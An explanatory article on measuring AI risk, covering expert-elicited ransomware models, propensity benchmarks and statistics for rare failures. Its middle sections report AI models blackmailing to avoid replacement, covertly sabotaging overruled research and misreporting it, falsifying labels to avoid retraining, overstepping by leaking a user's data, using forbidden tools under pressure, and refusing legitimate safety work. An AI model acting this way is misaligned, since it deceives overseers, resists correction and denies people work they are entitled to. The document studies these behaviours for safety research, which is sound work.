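Nobody can compare a survey about human extinction with past cases. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method that they have tried on harms that already happen. They developed it on cyberattacks in which people supply the intent. The propensity in the three-factor formula therefore belongs to the criminals, and an AI model's capability can change how many of them attack, how often they try and what they achieve. The basic equation is

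expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

If AI raised each of these four factors by only 50%, expected damage would rise about fivefold, because 1.5^4 ≈ 5.1.

The first step is to choose a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* selects nine of the 560 possible combinations, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on one another. In one, a criminal gang of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. The gang copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, hoping for an average payment of about $100,000.

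The second step is to break the scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. The researchers split the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as running their own code on the victim's machines. They include only the aims the attack needs, all of which the gang must achieve to succeed. The probability of achieving each aim is conditional on having achieved the previous one.

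Third comes the baseline, meaning the risk when AI gives attackers no significant help. The researchers assumed that about 200 ransomware groups are gangs of the right kind. They then assumed that 40% of those pursue companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in through a software flaw:

200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

The researchers rounded this to 10 gangs, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. They got the 1 by setting three of the fractions low together. If each low value had a 1 in 10 chance and the fractions were independent, all three would be low only 1 time in 1,000, so the 5th percentile would be higher than 1. The range of 1 to 40 is therefore too wide for those percentiles unless the fractions tend to be high or low together.

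They estimated the number of attempts from how many days of work an attack takes, which gave about 150 a year for one gang. Historical figures suggested 350, and they settled on a most likely value of 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The historical figures are a poor guide because sources count different things. Records of the LockBit ransomware operation suggest about three victims a year for each of its affiliates, the criminals who carried out attacks with its software. A global count of 493 million attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 attempts a year for each person involved.

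Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200, or 2,000 attempts a year. The mean is higher, because both ranges stretch further upwards than downwards. For quantities like these, the researchers use a distribution with a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Treating their percentiles as the limits, to keep the sum simple, gives 13.5 gangs making 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attempts a year.

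The probability of success is at least as uncertain. In a version of this model that Murray and colleagues sent to a reviewer, the most likely values were originally 50% for running code, 70% for gaining administrator privileges and 90% for collecting the files. Multiplying these gives about 32%, and the remaining steps reduce it further. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives about 4%, and multiplying the high ends gives 77%.

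### Adding the effect of AI

The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI that might indicate how much it helps an attacker. For the cyber models, the researchers used two sets of 40 tasks, Cybench (hacking-contest problems) and BountyBench (real software flaws). They ordered the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each set.

In the fifth step, experts judge what a given score would mean in the real world. The researchers ask them to imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate what each factor would be if the gang had full access to that model. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had already used experts to translate Cybench results into probabilities, and concluded that the models of the time gave attackers a slight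 advantage.

For the ransomware model, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, although the researchers skipped probabilities whose baseline was 85% or more.

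Finally, a computer combines the estimates by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times. Unlike the resampling in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, this method keeps each expert's answers together, so the result reflects any tendency for experts who expect AI to help a great deal at one step to expect it to help at the others.

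The model still does not directly link the number of criminals who attempt an attack to the success rate, although more will probably try if an attack becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave the figures at 10 gangs and a 2% success rate or to raise them to 40 gangs and 10%. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, the mean is 420 successful attacks a year. Averaging the two factors separately gives 25 gangs and a 6% success rate, which would mean only 300 successful attacks.

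The nine experts expected AI to increase the total risk from ransomware, and their simulated totals were so skewed that more than three quarters of them were below the mean, as in the three-factor example. The lower of the two AI levels in these results reflects the best scores as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so it does not describe today's models. The higher level assumes a model that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

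For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity experts. AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases are partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the mean.

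### How far the judgements can be checked

No data show how much a higher benchmark score helps real criminals, so the part of the model that accounts for AI depends on the experts' judgement. The researchers looked for signs of how carefully the nine experts had judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty on one factor.

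Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice false numbers. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware model, rewrote the reasons to match and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three and correctly identified whether each was too high or too low. But when they raised the chance of gaining administrator privileges from 70% to 90%, he said only that the estimates felt a little high. This suggests that an expert can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person and three numbers, and it can't show that the original values were right.

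Comparing Claude's estimates with the human experts' has the same limitation, since both could be wrong even where they agree. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

The model assumes that criminals get past every safeguard on the AI, and it leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response. Both choices push the estimate up. But the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and may miss rare, enormous losses, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They suggest that decision-makers may also want the probability that damage exceeds a given amount, which the expected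 loss doesn't provide.

A better check would be to publish predictions and wait for the results. The researchers hope to register forecasts before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. They also say one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to see the change in their own data. Attackers' tools and companies' defences will both have changed by then, so a rise would not prove that AI was the cause. But if no rise appeared, the researchers would have good reason to revise their estimates.

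## What tests of propensity measure

In the ransomware models, the intent to do harm comes from human criminals. When an AI agent might do harm on its own initiative, a risk estimate also has to include how often it would try. The most direct way to measure this is to test the agent in situations where it has the opportunity to do harm.

To test propensity, evaluators write a scenario in which an agent has a task, a means of doing harm and a reason to use it, such as a deadline or a threat to replace the agent. They also give the agent a safe option, even if it is only to stop and report that it could not finish. The tools are usually fake, so the test harms nobody. Because a language model's answers vary, evaluators run the scenario many times and count the runs in which the agent takes the harmful option.

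Suppose it does so in 6 of 20 runs. The measured rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments.) The interval covers only the luck of those 20 runs. The 30% is the probability of an attempt given this scenario, this prompt and this amount of pressure. To get a rate for ordinary use, an assessor has to add up the different kinds of situation the agent will meet:

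P(attempt) = P(S₁) × P(attempt | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(attempt | S₂) + ...

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are situations that don't overlap. A test estimates the conditional probability for one situation and gives no information about how often that situation arises.

### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested what models would do with dangerous abilities they may not have yet. It gave each agent a safe tool and a dangerous one, and told the agent that either would complete its task. The dangerous tool is simulated, which separates propensity from capability because even a model that knows little chemistry can choose a tool that makes a chemical weapon.

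The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. Sehwag and colleagues combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The pressures are lack of time, financial trouble, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power and weak oversight. (They call the last one "evaluation awareness", but it consists of telling the agent that few people will check what it does.)

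The instructions name the dangerous tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. After a first round without pressure, the agent gets up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, the later ones from senior executives. It can take up to 12 turns in each round. It may give up, but then the next message arrives. If it uses the dangerous tool at any point, the scenario counts against it.

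| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

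All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not describe current ones.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly weakens the models' safety training. However, an agent that goes through every round has 13 chances to misbehave, and an agent in the no-pressure condition has one. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, it would use it at some point in

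1 − 0.953^13 ≈ 47%

of scenarios. The measured figure was 46.1%, so repetition alone could account for GPT-4o's increase. It can't account for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose 3.7% would grow to only 39%. Even there, the repeated errors from the safe tool may have mattered as much as the messages.

Sehwag and colleagues also report that over 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message. That supports their view, although an agent that had given up in the previous round would start acting again at that point anyway. A version with 12 neutral messages would help settle the question.

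The effect of the tools' names is easier to interpret. In one scenario, the researchers renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" without changing the warnings or the tool's function. Across all scenarios, such renaming raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Real software tools rarely have names that describe the harm they can do, so the higher figure may be the better guide to how this model would behave in real use.

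An overall rate can also hide large differences between domains. With the original names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 31.3% of cybersecurity scenarios and 4.3% of biosecurity ones. Its overall rate of 15.8% is a poor estimate for either domain.

### Blackmail and later tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an early test of this kind, put 16 models into fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company email that it is about to be replaced and that the man responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, models from all developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A model could still refrain, but it would then be replaced or fail to achieve its goals.

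In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The combined rate would therefore depend on how often the model said it was in a test. The rate would be 31% if the model had called half of the runs real, and 50% if it had called 90% of them real.

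The gap suggests that tests can understate a propensity. But the researchers did not assign the model's beliefs at random, so runs in which the model took the emails at face value may have differed in other ways. A model's statement that a situation is real also may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Later Claude models do much better on this test. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing in tests and achieved perfect scores. But a low rate of misbehaviour on a test is weak evidence about other situations if the developer trained the model on something close to the test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar artificial situations, but it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus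 4.5 and later models did.

Anthropic also reduced the rate to zero by training a model on a small set of chats in which it advises users about ethical dilemmas. This is more encouraging because the model only gives advice in the chats but has to act through tools in the test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company works on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent finds records showing that it has already objected and that the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data needed for training with zeros, then reported that everything had gone to plan. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

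The model acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs, a rate of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 74%. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 altered or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

Another scenario gave quite different results. A company founder asks the agent to change financial records in a way that would hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Gemini, by far the worst model in the sabotage scenario, was in the middle here. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on such results, because they had refined the scenarios against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, until they found failures.

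### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators cannot tell from a high rate alone which part of a scenario produced it, but they can find out by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed.

Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt reversed the consequence and 27.8% when it stated none. In some of its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the refusal, then chose the false label because of what the correct one would lead to.

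The researchers then defined "non-compliant" more strictly. Under the original consequence, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in most of the other runs it returned no valid label, usually because it declined to choose. Anyone who quotes one of these percentages as the model's propensity to falsify labels needs to quote the prompt too.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, applied the same approach to scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. The researchers built 400 scenarios around harmless tasks that agents should be able to complete without scheming. They can independently vary four things:

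- whether the agent has a long-term goal, such as keeping itself running
- whether it faces consequences for failing to advance that goal
- how much advice it gets on pursuing the goal
- whether anybody monitors its actions, or its actions and its reasoning

A scenario that gives an agent no goal or advice tests whether the agent will scheme of its own accord, while one that gives it both tests whether it can scheme with guidance. Running both versions makes a failure to scheme easier to interpret. An agent that schemes in neither may be unable to, while one that schemes only with detailed advice has shown the ability without much inclination.

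Some of the five models tested schemed even with all four factors switched off. Assigning a long-term goal had the largest effect, and advice helped agents turn plans into actions. The Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. Monitoring only the agents' actions increased scheming in several models, so weak oversight may not deter an agent and may even prompt it to look for ways around the monitor.

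Ruan and colleagues describe an assigned goal as the strongest driver of scheming propensity, but by their own definition, a scenario that assigns a goal tests capability. An agent that deceives its user to pursue a goal someone else gave it is partly following instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about agents without such a goal.

The 400 scenarios are also not a fair sample of what agents do at work. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint. This selection suits a study of causes, but it makes the overall rates higher than they would be in scenarios chosen without looking at the results.

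### Asking a model what it would do

It would take much less effort to ask models how they would behave. Many safety assessments do this by describing a situation in a few lines and having the model choose from a list of possible actions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such questionnaires lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. A personality questionnaire is valid if people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way. Similarly, a model's answers are useful evidence about an agent only if they match what the model does when it is connected to tools, and if its behaviour carries over from one situation to another.

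They compare a questionnaire about a case with the same case as an agent would meet it at work. In the questionnaire, a model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, that it can copy itself secretly and that a copy could go on pursuing its goals. It then says whether it would make the copy. An agent at work would instead see chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade means its own replacement, think of copying itself and find a way to do it.

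The agent also acts over many steps and sees the result of each, while the questionnaire calls for one answer. A questionnaire could therefore overestimate or underestimate harmful behaviour. A model might say it would copy itself when, as an agent, it would never notice the opportunity. Or it might condemn an act when asked about it, then gradually end up doing it while trying to finish a task. Questionnaires also depend on models being able to predict their own behaviour and reporting it honestly.

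Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their case is preliminary and that the question is open. Some relevant evidence comes from Sehwag and colleagues, who asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models answered no in over 99% of cases on average, but used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios under pressure. This doesn't directly test self-prediction, because the question was about what the rules permitted, not what the model would do. But it does mean that knowledge of a rule can't be treated as evidence that an agent will follow it.

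### An outside evaluator's view

Simulated tasks avoid many of these problems but still have limits. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls finding out whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. The institute tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research at the company that uses them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

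The evaluators simulated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running inside the company. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone. Some of the research aimed to make models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing, so a model that objected to these aims had a reason to do the work badly.

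The tests found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small number of runs, but people read a subset of those and judged each one a false alarm. Usually the model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

The refusal rate in tests like these depends on how evaluators count attempts. A second model simulates the user and the tools, and it can rewind the conversation if the tested model refuses or suspects a test. Suppose a model refuses twice, then does the work after the second rewind. Its refusal rate is 0% if the evaluators count only the last attempt, 67% if they average over all three, and 100% if they count whether it ever refused. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately.

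The researchers found no sign that these models sabotaged the work in these scenarios, and they describe this as some evidence against a propensity to do so. They could not rule out that a model sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger they did not try. They also did not test other forms of sabotage, such as poisoning data. They had less evidence about GPT-5 because they lacked access to its full reasoning.

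The result is compatible with what Lynch and colleagues found later. In their sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered with the work in 8 of 20 runs, but it did so openly.

### Too little and too much

AISI's evaluators found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the safety research at all. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during AISI's real work, once when somebody asked it to help format text describing the test scenarios. Refusing openly is much better than secret sabotage, but an assistant that won't help with legitimate safety research also causes harm. A test that counts only forbidden acts would miss this problem, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

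Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a model in which an agent is likely to succeed when its position θ lies between a task's limits, b₁ and b₂. The model can represent failures on both sides of this band. However, if the band is narrow, simply multiplying two curves gives even an agent in the exact middle a low probability of success. With a slope of a = 1 and limits half a unit either side of the middle, that probability is only 39%.

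That would be wrong for many tasks. Suppose an agent may prefer red to blue, and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose badly. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger preference. But an agent with no preference should choose correctly both times. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore use

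P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (b₂ − b₁)/2 is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow. The probability is now exactly 1 in the middle. In the narrow example above, it is about 52% at the limits, close to the one half that the researchers intended.

An agent's position on the scale is the θ that makes its successes and failures most likely. For example, an agent that succeeds on tasks with a band from −2 to 1 and fails on tasks with a band from 0 to 3 probably has a θ between −2 and 0. Positions estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. The experiments used prompts to push models towards one end of a scale or the other, so θ describes a model together with its prompt.

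The traits tested so far, such as risk aversion and a preference for red, are very different from sabotage. The bands are also uncertain. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which covers 28 traits, one language model wrote tasks with intended bands, and another estimated each task's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the tasks, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%.

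A model's average position on a scale from obeying users to overriding them can also obscure failures in both directions. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder hide the payment. In another run, after he had told it to stop, it sent information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to continue in both cases. Its average might look moderate despite these serious errors, so an assessor would do better to report the two error rates separately.

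### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

Critics of these tests say, with some justification, that the scenarios are contrived and so overstate the risk. PropensityBench's safe tool never works, so the benchmark's average of 46.9% is not an estimate of the share of real tasks in which an agent does something dangerous. SchemeArena and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* selected scenarios in which models misbehaved.

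But such scenarios are possible. The 2025 blackmail study, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reported no known cases of such behaviour in real use. Lynch and colleagues can now point to one. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that an agent can try to coerce somebody without a researcher setting up the situation.

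Other critics worry that tests understate the risk because models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. The blackmail rates for Claude Opus 4 fit this view, but later results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the research in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Models may also behave worse in a test than in real use if they think nobody can get hurt. This may have happened with the two newer models in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

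More realistic simulations can reduce this problem. When AISI's evaluators simulated ordinary coding tasks, models could not reliably tell the simulations from real use. When asked, they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that a model would probably also suspect a test if the same sensitive work came up in real use, so its behaviour in the test might still be a reasonable guide to how it would act in real use.

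The two objections concern different terms of the sum at the start of this section. Contrivance mainly affects how often a situation arises, and suspicion affects what the agent does in it. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 tasks a firm logs, a safe tool fails while a forbidden one is available. At PropensityBench's average rate, agents would use the forbidden tool in about 1 of 21,000 tasks. Even if every model behaved better during the test because it suspected one, the true figure could not exceed 1 in 10,000, about twice the estimate.

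If the measured rate had been 0.1%, the estimate would be 1 in 10 million tasks, but the upper limit would still be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. The possibility that a model recognised the test therefore matters most when the measured rate is low.

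## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Tests of propensity often record a failure rate of zero. AISI's evaluators, for example, confirmed no sabotage in theirs. An agent that never fails in a test may still have a propensity above zero, and the fewer chances it had to fail, the higher that propensity could plausibly be.

### What zero failures show

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest propensity that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5% and solve for p:

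(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the propensity is about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

The bound means that an agent with a propensity above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. It is not an estimate of the propensity, which might be 0.2% or zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the propensity is below 0.3%. By Bayes' rule, that chance depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

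By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support a claim of "less than 1 in a million". If the agent fails once, she needs about 4.7 million trials.

### The chance of at least one failure

If the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The database agent commits a harmful act in 5 of every 10 million tasks. The probability that a test of 1,000 tasks catches it doing so is

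1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^1,000 ≈ 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. Over 10 million tasks in real use, the probability of at least one harmful act is

1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. So an agent that would pass almost any test of this size is nearly certain to delete a database once enough customers use it. The clean test doesn't come close to ruling this out, because its upper bound of 0.3% per task would allow 30,000 deletions in 10 million tasks.

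For n queries that each have a probability p of failure, n × p closely approximates the probability of at least one failure when it is far below 1, but becomes less accurate as it approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation in a footnote for a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer. It gives a probability of 1, but the true probability is 63%.

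### Failures that come together

Both formulas assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of a model that share the same weights.

Suppose the database agent still causes an average of five deletions per 10 million tasks, but they come in batches of 50, because a faulty software update or a widely copied instruction sets off many copies at once. The expected number of batches is then 0.1. If the batches are independent of each other, the probability of at least one deletion is

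1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

The chance of any deletion has dropped from 99.3% to 9.5%, but if any occur, there will be at least 50. Copies can also trigger one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who reports only the average of five deletions would hide the difference between a small, nearly certain loss and a large, unlikely one.

Dependence also makes a clean record less informative. In the batch example, most firms would see no deletions for a long time, however many tasks they logged, and would have no warning before the first bad day.

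The same problem arises inside a test. Suppose an evaluator gets her 1,000 trials by running 50 scenarios 20 times each. If every run of a scenario always ends the same way, she has only 50 independent trials, and her upper bound is about 6%, not 0.3%. Usually the runs are only partly alike. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, her 1,000 trials are worth about 95, and the upper bound is roughly 3%. To put a limit on an agent's propensity across many situations, she would do better to run 1,000 scenarios once each.

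### Forecasting from near misses

Repeated runs can also show how close an agent came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this information to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced.

The estimate starts from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and another has 1 in 10 billion, both may get a harmless answer the first time, and the ordinary test would then show no difference between them.

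Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes a very large number of samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could multiply together the probabilities of each successive word in the answer. This method doesn't count other answers that would be just as harmful.

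Next they rank the prompts by elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest value is a rough estimate of Q(100), and the highest of Q(1,000). A model that answers 100,000 prompts will probably receive one with an elicitation probability near Q(100,000), which the test is too small to estimate directly.

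To get from one to the other, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the maxima of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If so, the score at Q(n) rises linearly with ln n. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

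In an invented example, Q(100) is 10^(−6) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4). On a straight line of this kind, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6), or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10^(−4), or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^(−2.7), or about 1 in 460 |
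| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^(−1.8), or about 1 in 60 |

The developer has seen no prompt that works more than once in 10,000 attempts, but should expect users to find one that works once in 60.

The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability will exceed some threshold, such as one half. It also gives the chance that at least one answer will be harmful if the model answers each prompt once:

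1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure, with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that the overall probability can be high even when no prompt has a high elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned misuse. A model with its refusals removed wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

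The estimates were below the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence, though even an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

Some forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of roughly 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of this size may make little practical difference. But using one such forecast as a precise input to a risk estimate would be unwise.

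In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. In some cases, no prompt in the test worked at least half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

The researchers also tried to forecast power-seeking. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to an assistant) for uses such as sales or medicine. They combined these with multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's weights elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option.

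The published averages combine all three kinds of question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push the probability above one half were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

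These results show that the method can extrapolate a model's answers to a questionnaire. They do not show whether an agent with real tools would seek power, for the reasons Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

The forecasts also depend heavily on ten prompts, so a different test set could give a different line. The longest extrapolation the researchers could check was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in real use is a millionfold extrapolation, so the line would have to stay straight for another factor of a thousand beyond the range they checked.

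### Making rare answers common, then correcting

Jones and colleagues suggested that better sampling methods could make it more efficient to measure elicitation probabilities. Several papers from 2026 attempt this by making the rare behaviour more common in the sample, then correcting the estimate to account for the change.

Angell and colleagues use a standard technique called importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They sample answers from the unsafe version and give each one a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If p and q are those two probabilities, and h(x) is 1 when a judge model considers the answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

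(1/k) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version does so once in five. Harmful answers are then 2,000 times too common in the sample, so on average each should count as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is

(100 / 2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

which is right. An evaluator who took 500 answers from the original model would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

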